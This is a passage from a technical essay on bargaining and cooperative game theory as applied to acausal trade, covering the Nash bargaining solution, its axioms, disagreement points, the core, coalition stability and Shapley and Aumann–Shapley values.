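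The agents therefore need the weights that hold at the outcome they are jointly aiming for, here 2.4 to 1. If everyone uses these, no one has a reason to revise them. With additive separability, each agent can then work on its own. But to find the weights, each agent has to know how much each value system gains across the entire population.

### Why numbers alone don't fix the weights

One might hope that as the number of parties grows, the Nash solution approaches some sum that we could have written down beforehand. A simple case shows that it doesn't. Suppose *n* parties divide one unit of a resource, party *i* gets a utility of *a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* from a share *x<sub>i</sub>*, and everyone gets nothing without a deal. With equal exponents, the logarithm of the product is

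$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log(a_i x_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log a_i + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log x_i$$

The first term on the right is constant, so the parties should maximise the second, which they do by taking 1/*n* each. This holds for any number of parties. But the plain sum of utilities is largest if the party with the largest *a<sub>i</sub>* takes everything.

The implied weight of party *i* is *n*/*a<sub>i</sub>*. If the same share is worth 1 to one party and 1,000 to another, their weights are 1,000 to 1, no matter how many other parties there are. But because the frontier is flat, every division that uses up the resource has the same weighted sum, even one that gives it all to a single party. Maximizing the product gives the equal division, which nobody could recover from the weights.

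Treutlein gives an example in which this causes a coordination problem. Each of two agents can produce any pair of utilities for the two parties that adds up to 1, even if one is negative, and both parties get zero without a deal. The Nash solution gives each party 1. But if the first agent produces (2, −1) and the second produces (0.5, 0.5), both have maximised the correct weighted sum, and the second party ends up at −0.5. Treutlein shows that this cannot happen if the joint feasible set is strictly convex, meaning its frontier has no flat stretches. He considers the problem unlikely to matter in practice, and thinks that agents could also settle on a choice that stands out, such as (0.5, 0.5).

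Weights can be known in advance if the parties have a common currency, which distant partners do not. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Alice and Bob dividing tokens that they value differently. Splitting the tokens by the Nash solution wastes gains if Bob could instead take them all and pay Alice a fair share. Suppose the tokens are worth three dollars in total to Bob and one dollar in total to Alice. If they split the tokens equally, Bob gets $1.50 and Alice gets $0.50. If Bob takes everything and pays Alice $1.50, he is no worse off and she gains a dollar. This is also the Nash solution once we include payments in the feasible set, assuming that utility is linear in money. A dollar has the same weight whoever holds it, so the parties maximise the unweighted sum of dollar values and then share it equally.

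For a continuum of players, the sum becomes an integral over the measure *μ* of types:

$$\max_x\ \int \log\big(x(t) - d(t)\big)\, d\mu(t)$$

Multiplying infinitely many gains would be useless, because the product is infinite if every gain is two and zero if every gain is one half. Averaging the logarithms of the gains avoids this problem. *The Nash social welfare function for a measure space of individuals* (Kaneko 1981) extended Nash's product to infinite populations. *Reformulation of the Nash social welfare function for a continuum of individuals* (Kaneko 1984) derived it more directly and showed that one of the earlier axioms, on the continuity of the social ranking, was unnecessary.

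The implied sum is now the integral of *x*(*t*)/*g*(*t*) over the same measure. If there is one unit of the resource per person, everyone gets one unit, even if their *a*(*t*) differ. Each individual is negligible, but a group's weight still depends on how much its members gain.

### Reasons to multiply gains

If the weights come from the Nash product, this particular weighted sum is only as well justified as the product. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) observe that adding up utilities seems like the obvious, theory-neutral way to find a compromise, and that people often ignore an alternative based on contractualism, which derives moral rules from what people could agree to. Bargaining theorists usually defend the Nash solution with axioms.

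Three of these are fairly uncontroversial. The outcome should be Pareto optimal, it shouldn't depend on the arbitrary scale and zero point of anyone's utility function, and relabelling the parties should only relabel the gains. Nash added a bargaining version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the parties lose some options but keep the disagreement point and the outcome they would have chosen, they should still choose that outcome.

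The table of outcomes A to D in the third section shows why this is attractive. Adding option D, which nobody would choose, reversed the ranking of A and B under both normalisations. If C is the disagreement point, the Nash solution is a lottery with an 11/12 chance of B and a 1/12 chance of A, whether or not D is available.

But parties might reasonably disagree with this axiom. Alice could lose every option she prefers to the chosen deal, while Bob keeps all of his, and the deal would stay the same. In ordinary negotiations, we would expect her to lose some leverage. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and* (2025) weakens the axiom so that outcomes can respond to these shifts in bargaining power. The resulting solutions still use weighted products of utilities, but with a separate set of weights for each outcome.

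In 1988, Terje Lensberg replaced the disputed axiom with *multilateral stability*. Suppose all parties agree on a deal, and then some parties' payoffs are held fixed while the rest renegotiate. The axiom requires the rest to arrive at the payoffs they already had. The Nash solution satisfies it because the fixed parties' gains are a constant factor in the product, so the others maximise the full product by maximising the product of their own gains. Lensberg proved that for any number of parties, this axiom and the three uncontroversial ones together imply the Nash solution.

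Treutlein finds this axiom very appealing, and it seems especially useful with billions of partners. An agent deciding how to balance two value systems can hold fixed what all the others get and maximize the product of those two systems' gains, without reopening the entire deal.

The Nash solution can also be derived from models that don't start from fairness axioms. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, one party proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counteroffer. If two parties who value money linearly are dividing a dollar, and each rejection carries a 10 percent chance that negotiations break down, the first proposer gets about 53 cents. As the risk of breakdown approaches zero, the split approaches 50 cents each, which is the Nash solution. The split also approaches the Nash solution for other utility functions.

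*Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima* (1981) shows how a Nash-type product can arise in elections. Two candidates compete for voters, who are more likely to vote for a platform the more they like it. Suppose, for example, that a voter's probability of choosing each platform is proportional to the utility it offers her. When the two platforms are equally good for her, raising her utility by 1 percent wins a candidate the same expected fraction of a vote, whoever she is. Candidates therefore seek the largest total percentage gain in voters' utilities, as in the Nash solution.

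These results matter for acausal trade mostly because a rule that follows from several different starting points should be easier for partners to find independently. Treutlein also searched Google Scholar for the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, and consistently got more than ten times as many papers for Nash's. He admits that Nash's fame and the earlier publication of his solution may explain some of this. I put less weight on the models of offers and elections than on the axioms, since distant partners don't make offers or vote.

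### Combining the average and the minimum

In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) defends the product from behind a veil of ignorance, where you don't know which party you will be. A utilitarian behind the veil maximises the average utility, and an egalitarian maximises the utility of whoever is worst off. The utilitarian needs to know how likely you are to be each party, and the egalitarian needs the zero point of each party's utility function. Both also need the scale of each function, and Garrabrant has no independent way of finding it.

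Without a fixed scale for utility, the utilitarian and egalitarian approaches can both give very bad results. If Cookie Monster gets an enormous amount of utility from every cookie, the utilitarian should give him nearly all the resources. If Oscar the Grouch can never get more than a tiny fraction of a unit of utility, the egalitarian should devote nearly everything to him.

Garrabrant suggests choosing the scales so that the utilitarian and egalitarian approaches agree. If we know the probabilities and zero points, and everyone can get a positive utility at the same time, we can find the outcome that maximises the average logarithm of the parties' utilities, then rescale each utility function so that everyone's utility is 1 there. No feasible outcome can now have an average above 1, for the same reason that the Nash outcome maximises a weighted sum. The minimum can't exceed the average,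 so it can't be above 1 either. A utilitarian and an egalitarian can therefore both accept the Nash outcome. In the example with two value systems, the new units are 0.172 and 0.137 of the old ones.

Garrabrant acknowledges that other scales can also make the two approaches agree on some outcome if we only require the minimum to be as large as possible. The Nash outcome is unique if everyone must also end up with the same utility. I doubt that the argument will persuade a utilitarian who believes that some parties have more at stake than others, because the rescaling removes this difference. Garrabrant replies that one might still want the Nash solution for fairness. But the argument is useful for partners who have no common scale, because it replaces the scale with the probabilities and the zero points, which he thinks are easier to determine.

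The product also differs from any weighted sum in how it ranks lotteries. Suppose again that a single gift can go to Alice or Bob. If either gets it for certain, the product of their utilities is zero. If they toss a coin, each expects half a gift and the product is a quarter. So maximising the product means strictly preferring the toss, as Diamond wanted, and this violates the first condition of Harsanyi's theorem. But once Bob has lost the toss, someone still maximising the product of his and Alice's expected utilities would toss the coin again, so agents who use the product must choose a policy once and stick to it. A large population may not need the coin, since half of the agents can give to Alice and half to Bob.

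### Zero points, vetoes and idle partners

The Nash solution doesn't depend on how each party's utility is scaled, but it does depend on the disagreement point. Treutlein illustrates this with a game in which two players get 3 each if both pursue their own interests, although they could get 4 each. If the disagreement point is 3 each, the Nash solution is 4 each. But if one player can threaten an action that would leave it with 2 and the other with −3, and this becomes the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the threatening player 4.75 and the other 2.5, less than the 3 it would get without bargaining. The weights, which were equal, become 2 to 1 in favour of the player who made the threat.

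Even without threats, there is more than one possible zero. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, show that the product is the only social welfare function that meets their rationality criteria, but they measure utilities from an "origin", a state that is among the worst for everybody. In the example with two value systems, the natural origin is a universe where no one works for either. If we put both zeros there and keep the exponents, the outcome is (0.87, 0.50) instead of (0.92, 0.39), and the implied weights are 1.7 to 1. If the values are diverse enough, an origin may not exist. Someone who wants happy lives could rank an empty universe among the worst outcomes, while someone who cares only about avoiding suffering could rank it among the best.

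Some parties may also have nothing to gain. If one party's gain is zero in every permitted outcome, the product of all the gains is always zero too, and the rule can't rank the outcomes. In parts of his discussion, Treutlein leaves such parties out of the product but still requires that they don't become worse off. This works for values that no one can affect. It works less well for directly opposed values, such as wanting more green and wanting less, because any change in the total makes one of the parties worse off. And a party that dislikes everything the others might do for each other can veto the entire deal. Billions of value systems presumably include some like this. The rest would have to exclude them, but the Nash solution has no rule for deciding whom to exclude.

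The solution also doesn't account for how much each party contributes. The axiom about relabelling is based only on what the parties can achieve together and what they get without a deal. Suppose three parties can divide a surplus of 3 units. If the disagreement point is the same, each party gets one unit whether all three contribute a unit each or the first two contribute everything. Treutlein thinks fairness should take contributions into account. The first two parties may also prefer to make their own deal and keep all 3 units.

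### Would a market lead to the same outcome?

In some markets, supply and demand produce the Nash solution. In Oesterheld's cake example, one person likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and the other likes both equally. Suppose there is one unit of each flavour, and both people get the same number of tokens to buy cake with. If the flavours have the same price, the first person buys all the strawberry and the second buys all the vanilla. This division also maximises the product of their utilities, and multiplying the second person's utilities by five doesn't change it. With linear utilities like these, a market with equal budgets always maximises the product, and unequal budgets have the same effect as unequal exponents. Treutlein's citations in support of the Nash solution include a paper by Sonja Brangewitz and Jan-Philip Gamp on its connection with competitive markets.

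Some people have argued that acausal trade leads to the Nash solution in the same way. In a simple example, Alice wants apples and Bob wants oranges. Alice can produce 4 oranges by giving up 3 apples, and Bob can produce 4 apples by giving up 3 oranges. They expand this trade until supply equals demand at some price. The argument requires that the outcome have the greatest possible value at this price, and that the two sides' gains be worth the same. If Alice gains *x* apples and Bob gains *y* oranges, an apple must then be worth *y*/*x* oranges. The weights on apples and oranges are therefore in the ratio of 1/*x* to 1/*y*, as in the Nash solution. With more parties, the same algebra works with one price for each value system.

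The algebra is correct, but supply and demand don't imply that both gains must be worth the same. In a market, what each side *delivers* is worth as much as what it receives. Its gain is what it receives minus what it gave up to deliver its own goods, so one side can gain much more than the other even when they exchange goods of equal value.

We can check this with Alice and Bob from the first section, who have 10 and 5 units of resources. Let *q* be the number of units of Alice's utility that trade for one unit of Bob's. Alice spends resources on Bob until giving him another unit of utility would reduce hers by *q*, which happens when she has spent *q*²/2. By the same calculation, Bob keeps *q*²/2 for his own goals and spends the rest on Alice. She gives him *q* units of utility, worth *q*² units of hers, and he gives her 5 − *q*²/2. The two amounts are equal if *q* is about 1.83.

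| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10 | 3.16 |
| Market | 11.67 | 3.65 |
| Nash solution | 11.31 | 3.84 |

Both deals are Pareto optimal, but the market is better for Alice and the Nash solution is better for Bob. So the analogy with ordinary trade doesn't establish the Nash solution unless we already believe that both sides' gains should be worth the same. Partners who can't help anyone also fare differently, since they get a share of the gains under the Nash solution but would have nothing to sell in a market.

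## Could a subgroup do better by leaving the deal?

Under the Nash solution, parties sometimes share gains they could keep by making a smaller deal among themselves. In the last section's example, two parties contribute the entire surplus but get only two thirds of it.

A coalition *blocks* an outcome if it can make all of its members better off by acting on its own. The *core* is the set of feasible outcomes that no coalition blocks. Donald Gillies first defined it explicitly, for games in which the parties can pay each other. Aumann's *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (1961) extended the definition to games without payments. Distant partners need this version because they have no money to exchange.

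### Leaving without telling anyone

The partners never negotiated a deal, so a coalition would leave it by no longer working for non-members' values. Each member would then maximise a weighted sum of only the members' utilities, and take its own decision as evidence that the other members, who reason similarly, are doing the same. Treutlein thinks superrational agents could cooperate with a subset of the parties in this way, so he considers stability an important requirement for any compromise.

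If utilities are additively separable, a coalition's best plan doesn't depend on what outsiders do, because outsiders' actions only add some amount to each member's total utility. But the size of this amount can determine whether the members gain by leaving, so a coalition still has to guess how outsiders will behave.

### Three parties and one prize

Some games have no stable outcome. Suppose three parties divide a prize of 1 by majority vote, so any two can take all of it. If they each get a third, two of them can leave and take half each. The third can then offer one of these two 0.6 and keep 0.4, which is better for both. The party that lost its partner can then make a similar offer, and so on without end.

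To keep all three pairs from leaving, each pair would have to get at least 1. Adding these three requirements counts every party twice, so the parties would need at least 1.5 in total. They have only 1, so the core is empty.

We can test any game with transferable utility in a similar way. Imagine that each party divides its time among the coalitions it belongs to. Coalition *S* is active for a fraction *w<sub>S</sub>* of the time, which is the same for all its members, and each party's fractions add up to 1. If *v*(*S*) is what coalition *S* can produce when it is active all the time, and *N* is the grand coalition, the game is *balanced* if

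$$\sum_{S} w_S\, v(S) \;\le\; v(N)$$

for every such timetable. In the majority game, each pair can be active half the time, which produces 3 × ½ × 1 = 1.5. This is more than the three parties can produce together, so the game isn't balanced. Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley proved independently in the 1960s that a game with transferable utility has a nonempty core if and only if it is balanced. The timetable is an interpretation of the weights that Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, also uses.

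Herbert Scarf extended half of this result in 1967 to games without transferable utility, where we can't add up what different parties get. Suppose we list a utility for each party, and every coalition in some timetable can secure the listed utilities for its members. The game is balanced if, in every such case, all the parties together can secure the whole list. Scarf showed that every balanced game has a nonempty core. Shapley's *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (1972) gave a new proof. Without transferable utility, however, a game that isn't balanced may still have stable outcomes.

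### When two parties are better off without the third

Treutlein uses a three-party game to show that the Nash solution can be unstable even when stable outcomes exist. Each party chooses one of the options below, or a mixture of them. The three numbers for each option are what it contributes to parties 1, 2 and 3.

| | Work for oneself | Help parties 1 and 2 | Help everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | (3, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
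| Party 2 | (0, 3, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Party 3 | (0, 0, 3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | – |

Without a deal, each party works for itself and gets 3. In the Nash solution, parties 1 and 2 spend two thirds of their effort on helping everyone and one third on helping each other, while party 3 still works for itself. Parties 1 and 2 end up with about 4.33 each, and party 3 with about 5.67. So party 3 gains twice as much as either of the others, although it does nothing for them.

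If parties 1 and 2 ignore party 3 and choose the middle option, they get 5 each, whatever party 3 does. They therefore block the Nash solution. They also block the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives the parties (4.5, 4.5, 5) if we measure each party's best attainable gain over all feasible outcomes. Even equal gains for everyone, which lead to (4.6, 4.6, 4.6), would give parties 1 and 2 less than the 5 they can get on their own.

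The outcome (5, 5, 3) is stable. In the other stable outcomes, parties 1 and 2 divide their gains less evenly, but party 3 still gets exactly 3, so it gains nothing from the deal.

Parties 1 and 2 would be worse off including party 3 in the deal, even if it helped them. To help, party 3 would have to give up the 3 units it produces for itself. Parties 1 and 2 would each lose 0.75 by shifting enough effort to the last option to make up for this loss, but would each gain only 0.5 from party 3's help.

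If party 3's help were worth 1 to each of the others instead, a deal among all three could give them (5.1, 5.1, 3.6). This deal is stable and leaves everyone better off than if only parties 1 and 2 cooperated. The Nash solution would give them about (4.56, 4.56, 5.33), so parties 1 and 2 would still leave. The Nash solution can therefore give a party too much to keep the others in the deal, even when including that party could benefit everyone.

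Having all parties maximise the same weighted sum doesn't solve this problem. In the original game, the weights implied by the Nash solution are 1, 1 and ½. With these weights, the Nash outcome totals 4.33 + 4.33 + 2.83 = 11.5, and the stable outcome totals 5 + 5 + 1.5, which is also 11.5. Both outcomes lie on a flat part of the frontier, so parties who agree on the weights may still end up at the Nash outcome, which is unstable. If party 3's weight is 0.4, only the stable outcome maximises the sum, and nobody finds it worthwhile to help party 3 even though everybody includes its values in their calculations.

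### What the leavers expect from everyone else

In this example, parties 1 and 2 don't rely on party 3, so its response doesn't matter to them. Usually, though, a coalition can lose from how outsiders respond. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025), in *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*, compare several assumptions about that response. If outsiders carry on as before, coalitions can leave so easily that there is often no stable outcome. Under Aumann's more cautious assumption, a coalition leaves only if all its members gain however outsiders respond, so fewer coalitions leave and the core is larger.

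The difference matters for ordinary cartels too. Suppose the firms in an industry agree to limit their output to keep prices high. According to *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024), a cartel of all the firms can be stable however many there are if they expect it to dissolve completely when one leaves. If they expect the others not to react, it can be stable only if there are few firms, demand is relatively low or their costs differ significantly. A firm that leaves would like the others to keep prices high while it sells more.

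In acausal trade, a coalition that leaves the deal should expect outsiders to behave differently than if it had stayed, even though they can't observe its departure and it can't causally influence them. If outsiders reason as the leavers do, the coalition's decision to leave is evidence that the outsiders have also stopped helping people outside their own group. Expecting them to carry on as before would be like defecting against a copy of yourself and expecting the copy to cooperate.

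Aumann's assumption seems too pessimistic, because it allows outsiders to hurt the leavers even when this also hurts the outsiders themselves. Treutlein doesn't want stability to depend on threats, so he assumes that outsiders may form any coalitions and may neglect the leavers completely, but that each coalition chooses a plan that is Pareto optimal for its members. The leavers count on each outsider for only the smallest contribution it would make to them under any such plan.

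### Why separable utilities guarantee a stable outcome

Under this assumption, the core is never empty if utilities are additively separable (Treutlein, Theorem 65). The proof shows that the game is balanced, using the same kind of timetable as in the majority game.

Suppose every coalition in a timetable could secure the same list of utilities for its members, with a plan that wastes none of their possible gains. We have to show that all parties together can secure this list. Each party can divide its effort among its coalitions' plans according to the timetable, because parties can mix their options.

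Party 1 gets at least as much from party 2 as it had counted on. While they are in the same coalition, party 2 contributes what the shared plan requires. Each party's fractions of time add up to 1, and the two spend the same amount of time together, so they also spend equal fractions of their time in coalitions without each other. For this remaining fraction, party 1's coalitions had counted only on the minimum from party 2. Party 2 is then following the plans of its other coalitions, and by definition none of them gives party 1 less than the minimum.

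The same is true for every pair of parties, and because contributions add up, each party gets at least its payoff on the list. The game is therefore balanced, so a stable outcome exists by Scarf's theorem.

As Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis explain, Scarf had already proved in 1971 that under Aumann's assumption the core is nonempty for any game with continuous, quasi-concave payoffs. Separable utilities with mixed options are quasi-concave. Treutlein adds that stable outcomes still exist if outsiders don't make threats.

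The theorem doesn't apply to the majority game, because the game's utilities aren't separable. One vote wins nothing and two votes win the entire prize, so a vote's contribution depends on how others vote. Treutlein leaves open what happens in acausal trade if some value systems are not separable. The theorem doesn't determine which stable outcome partners should choose. In the previous example, every stable outcome leaves party 3 with no gain.

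### How two parties' cooperation harms a third

The guarantee no longer holds if the leavers expect outsiders to act selfishly, which seems the natural case. In a second example from Treutlein, party 3 benefits from what the other two do for themselves.

To picture it, suppose party 1 likes cathedrals and party 2 likes temples. Both also like gardens, and party 3 likes any large stone building. Parties 1 and 2 can each build what they like best, plant a garden, or plant a garden with stone pavilions:

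| | Favourite building | Garden | Garden with pavilions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | (5, 0, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Party 2 | (0, 5, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |

Party 3 can produce 5 for itself and nothing for the others.

Without cooperation, parties 1 and 2 build a cathedral and a temple, and the utilities are (5, 5, 15). If parties 1 and 2 cooperate only with each other, they plant two gardens and get 8 each, but party 3 gets only the 5 that it produces itself. Pavilions in both gardens would give the three parties (6, 6, 17), which is better for everybody than no cooperation. This is also the Nash solution if the disagreement point is (5, 5, 15). But parties 1 and 2 would block this deal, because they would get 8 each instead of 6 by cooperating only with each other.

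Now suppose a party or coalition that leaves expects outsiders to act selfishly. Party 3 expects to get 15 on its own, so it rejects anything less. Treutlein concludes that parties 1 and 2 must each get at least 8, and that the core is empty because (8, 8, 15) isn't feasible.

The first part is too strong, because by his own definition a coalition blocks an outcome only if all its members do better. Giving one of the two parties 8 can therefore be enough to prevent this. The other must still get at least the 5 it can secure alone, so parties 1 and 2 need at least 13 between them. But if they bring party 3 up to 15, they can keep at most 12.67 in total, by spending five sixths of their effort on gardens with pavilions and one sixth on plain gardens. So the core is indeed empty.

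The proof of Theorem 65 fails here because party 1 contributes 5 to party 3 when it acts selfishly, but contributes nothing to party 3 when it plants a garden for party 2. Party 3 demands 15 on the assumption that the other two won't cooperate without it. Under Treutlein's more cautious assumption, party 3 can count on only 5 by itself, and (8, 8, 5) is stable.

Party 3 might also be unsure what the others would do. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026) studies coalitions that assign probabilities to the ways outsiders might group themselves, an approach that seems well suited to partners who can't observe each other. If party 3 assigns probability *p* to the other two cooperating without it, it expects 15 − 10*p* from leaving.

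A stable outcome can give party 3 at most 8.75. It gets this when party 1 spends three quarters of its effort on its cathedral and one quarter on a garden, and party 2 plants a garden. The utilities are then (8.75, 5, 8.75), and parties 1 and 2 can't both do better without party 3. If parties 1 and 2 each still expect only 5 on their own, stable outcomes exist as long as *p* is at least 62.5 percent. So whether a stable outcome exists depends on how likely party 3 thinks the others are to cooperate without it.

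Treutlein considers the example a strong argument against using selfish behaviour as the disagreement point. The example also qualifies the idea that acausal trade benefits everyone involved. Party 3 would be best off if nobody cooperated with partners elsewhere except in deals that included party 3, such as the one with the pavilions. Once other parties discover that they can help each other, party 3 loses the benefits it used to get by accident and has nothing to offer in exchange for them.

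How often this happens depends on how many value systems benefit from what others do for themselves, and I know of no estimate of that number. A deal can avoid some of the damage if its participants give weight to outsiders' values, but in this example parties 1 and 2 would have to give up some of their gains to do so.

### Is it better to include everyone?

CLR's post on cooperation heuristics gives a more practical reason for smaller deals. An agent who includes more value systems may get help from more agents, but each of those agents then has to divide its attention among more value systems. It is easier to work out whom one can help most among three value systems than among three hundred. The post concludes that agents should mainly include those with whom they expect to gain a lot, and that the gains don't come from the number of participants.

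This also undermines the argument that we should take acausal trade seriously, even if it probably doesn't work, because our decisions would influence vastly more of the universe if it did. CLR replies that we would also have to divide our attention among many more value systems.

According to the post, agents with unlimited computing power would gain most by including everyone. A larger coalition can do anything a smaller one can, and often more, but the extra options don't necessarily benefit the original members. In Treutlein's first example, thinking uses no resources, yet parties 1 and 2 still lose from any deal in which party 3 gains.

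Agents who settle on a policy before they know their position might still agree to include weak contributors. Suppose the numbers in the first example measure the same agent's utility in each position. If all three positions are equally likely, the agent's expected utility is about 4.33 under the stable outcome (5, 5, 3) and 4.78 under the Nash solution. It prefers the Nash solution if its chance of being party 3 is above 20 percent.

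### Finding the other members

Members of a coalition must also agree on who belongs to it. Treutlein warns that if the grand coalition is unstable, partners would struggle to find the right coalition, making acausal trade even harder. With 100 value systems, there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible coalitions.

The problem is easy in his first example because parties 1 and 2 are in exactly the same position. If party 1 decides to drop party 3, this is good evidence that party 2 does too. The same kind of similarity makes acausal trade possible.

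In the majority game, similarity has the opposite effect. All three parties are in the same position, so none has a reason to choose one partner over the other. If they all follow the rule "join the next party in the ring", party 1 chooses party 2, party 2 chooses party 3 and party 3 chooses party 1. No two parties choose each other, so no coalition forms.

Real value systems would probably fall somewhere between these cases. CLR expects groups to form around shared priorities, but also to overlap. For instance, value systems A, B, C and D might favour one project, and E, F, G and H another, while A, F and H share a third. Agents with value system A would then have to decide how much effort to give to each of their two groups, and the other members of both groups would have to guess that decision.

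A party that guesses wrong about what the others will do can end up worse off by cooperating. If party 1 in the first example helps party 2, but party 2 and party 3 work only for themselves, party 1 gets 2.5, less than the 3 it gets without any cooperation. Superrationalizing is a danger here too, because agents who contribute a lot may assume that everyone will adopt a rule that excludes weak contributors. If distant partners follow different rules, they will work for different coalitions, because they can't talk to each other to discover the mismatch and correct it.

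### A disagreement point that takes coalitions into account

Treutlein proposes a new disagreement point that doesn't assume selfish outsiders and doesn't involve threats. Each party gets the most that it can produce for itself, plus the minimum that it can count on from the others:

$$d_j = \max_{a_j}\, u_{j,j}(a_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} m_{i,j}$$

Here *u<sub>j,j</sub>*(*a<sub>j</sub>*) is what party *j* produces for itself with action *a<sub>j</sub>*, and *m<sub>i,j</sub>* is the least that party *i* contributes to party *j* in any plan that is Pareto optimal for some coalition that includes *i*. The *m<sub>i,j</sub>* are the same minimum contributions as in Theorem 65.

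In the garden example, this lowers party 3's disagreement utility from 15 to 5, so the disagreement point becomes (5, 5, 5). That seems right, because party 3 can no longer claim benefits that depend on the others not cooperating. The Nash solution then moves from (6, 6, 17) to (7, 7, 11).

The Nash solution remains unstable in both of Treutlein's examples, although he suggests that the new disagreement point leads to a stable solution. Parties 1 and 2 still prefer the 8 each they can get by themselves to the 7 the new solution gives them. In the first example, the new disagreement point is (3, 3, 3), the same as before, so the Nash solution doesn't change.

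No subgroup could do better by leaving if the disagreement point were itself in the core. The Nash solution leaves nobody worse off than the disagreement point, so any coalition that could block the solution could also have blocked the disagreement point. But bargaining would then change very little, because no outcome can make all parties better off than they are at a point in the core. In the first example, if the parties start at (5, 5, 3), they stay there. The parties would also first have to choose which stable outcome to use as the disagreement point, and Treutlein leaves open how they should choose.

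## What is each party's share if it is paid for its contribution?

Treutlein thinks fairness should take contributions into account, which the Nash solution doesn't do. The core, the set of outcomes that no coalition can block, reflects contributions only indirectly, and it can contain many outcomes or none. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives each party a definite share based on what it would add to each coalition it could join.

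### Averaging over arrival orders

Suppose for now that utility is transferable, so coalition *S* can produce a total of *v*(*S*) and divide it freely. The parties enter a room one at a time, and each receives whatever its arrival adds to the total. This *marginal contribution* depends on who is already there, so Shapley takes the average over all orders:

$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

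Here *N* is the set of all *n* parties, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* arrive before party *i*.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with the following four properties. The shares add up to *v*(*N*). Parties that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share. A party that never adds anything gets nothing. If the same parties take part in two projects, each party's share of both together is the sum of its shares in each. Neyman's *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (2001) describes the resulting shares as a sort of average outcome, or as an estimate of what each party can expect before play begins.

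The standard example is the *glove market*. One party has a left glove, two others each have a right glove, and a pair is worth 1. The left glove's owner completes a pair unless they arrive first, which happens in two of the six orders, so their share is 2/3. A right glove's owner completes a pair only if they arrive second, just after the left glove's owner. This happens in one of the six orders for each of them, so each gets 1/6.

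The core gives the left glove everything. If one right-glove owner got anything, the left-glove owner and the other right-glove owner would have less than 1 between them and could do better by pairing up without it. Under the Shapley value, the left-glove owner and either of the others together get 5/6, so they would rather leave and share 1. The Shapley value is therefore not always stable. It gives each right-glove owner credit for what its glove would have been worth if the other right glove were unavailable, whereas in the core, competition between the two owners brings the price down to zero.

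### When the parties are too small to count

With one left glove and *k* right gloves, the Shapley value gives the owner of the left glove *k*/(*k* + 1), so the gap to the core shrinks as *k* grows. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) studies large populations directly, using axioms such as symmetry and linearity to define values for games in which no individual has special significance.

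Aumann and Shapley also tried to keep the random orders, but this failed. According to *A Reformulation of Aumann-Shapley Random Order Values of Non-Atomic Games* (2022), they arrived at an "Impossibility Principle": no way of assigning probabilities to the orders yields a value for the standard class of smooth games with a continuum of players. One obstacle is that we can't shuffle a continuum the way we can shuffle a finite population, by giving each member an independent random arrival time. The players who had arrived by noon generally wouldn't form a group with a well-defined size, so we couldn't say what the group is worth.

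The solution is to consider random orders in a large but finite population. Suppose each member arrives at an independent random time, with all times between 0 and 1 equally likely. At time *t*, the expected fraction of the population that has arrived is *t*, and with a million equal members, its standard deviation is at most 0.05 percentage points. Every sizeable type is also present in nearly its usual proportion. A new arrival therefore almost always joins a scaled-down copy of the whole population, which *Values and Derivatives* calls a "perfect sample".

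For a continuum, we can skip the orders and use the perfect samples. Let *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>K</sub>*) be the worth of a coalition that contains an amount *x<sub>k</sub>* of each type *k*, and let *m<sub>k</sub>* be the total amount of type *k* in the population. The *Aumann–Shapley value* pays each unit of type *k*

$$\varphi_k = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}(t m_1, \dots, t m_K)\, dt$$

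A small group's share is its marginal contribution to a copy of the population at scale *t*, averaged over all scales from 0 to 1. This is called the *diagonal formula* because the copies lie on a straight line from the empty coalition to the full one. Coalitions whose mix of types is very different from the population's have no effect on the shares.

The result is especially simple if a coalition's worth depends on a single total, such as its resources. Suppose many small agents own all the resources, and a project succeeds once its participants have 60 percent of them. A group that owns a tenth of the resources then gets almost exactly a tenth of the project's value. Neyman gives a general result of this kind for voting games with many small voters. The threshold hardly matters unless it is very close to zero or to the total. This would support weighting partners by their resources, as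 long as every unit of resources is equally useful.

Gloves are different because the two kinds are useful only together. Suppose left gloves have mass 1 and right gloves have mass 2, so a sample at scale *t* has *t* left gloves and 2*t* right gloves. An additional left glove always makes a new pair, while an additional right glove never does. Owners therefore get 1 per left glove and nothing for right gloves, as in the core.

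Finite markets approach this result slowly. With twice as many right gloves as left ones, the left side gets 67 percent of the total if there is one left glove, 73 percent if there are two and 88 percent if there are ten. Aumann and Shapley (1970), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV*, prove that the agreement with the core extends beyond gloves to suitable games in which, roughly, doubling a coalition without changing its mix of members doubles its worth.

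### Equal numbers of gloves

If there are as many left gloves as right ones, every perfect sample contains equal numbers of both. Adding a left glove to such a sample adds no worth, but removing one destroys a pair. The worth of a coalition therefore has a kink at the points that the diagonal formula uses, so the derivative doesn't exist there.

When the two sides are exactly balanced, symmetry still gives each of them half. The core contains every division between the sides, from everything for the left to everything for the right, and the value is its midpoint. But any imbalance, however small, gives everything to the scarcer side. Suppose two partners who can't communicate each estimate which of two complementary abilities is scarcer in the universe. If their estimates differ by only a fraction of a percent but fall on opposite sides of balance, one partner will assign the whole surplus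 to the first ability and the other will assign it all to the second.

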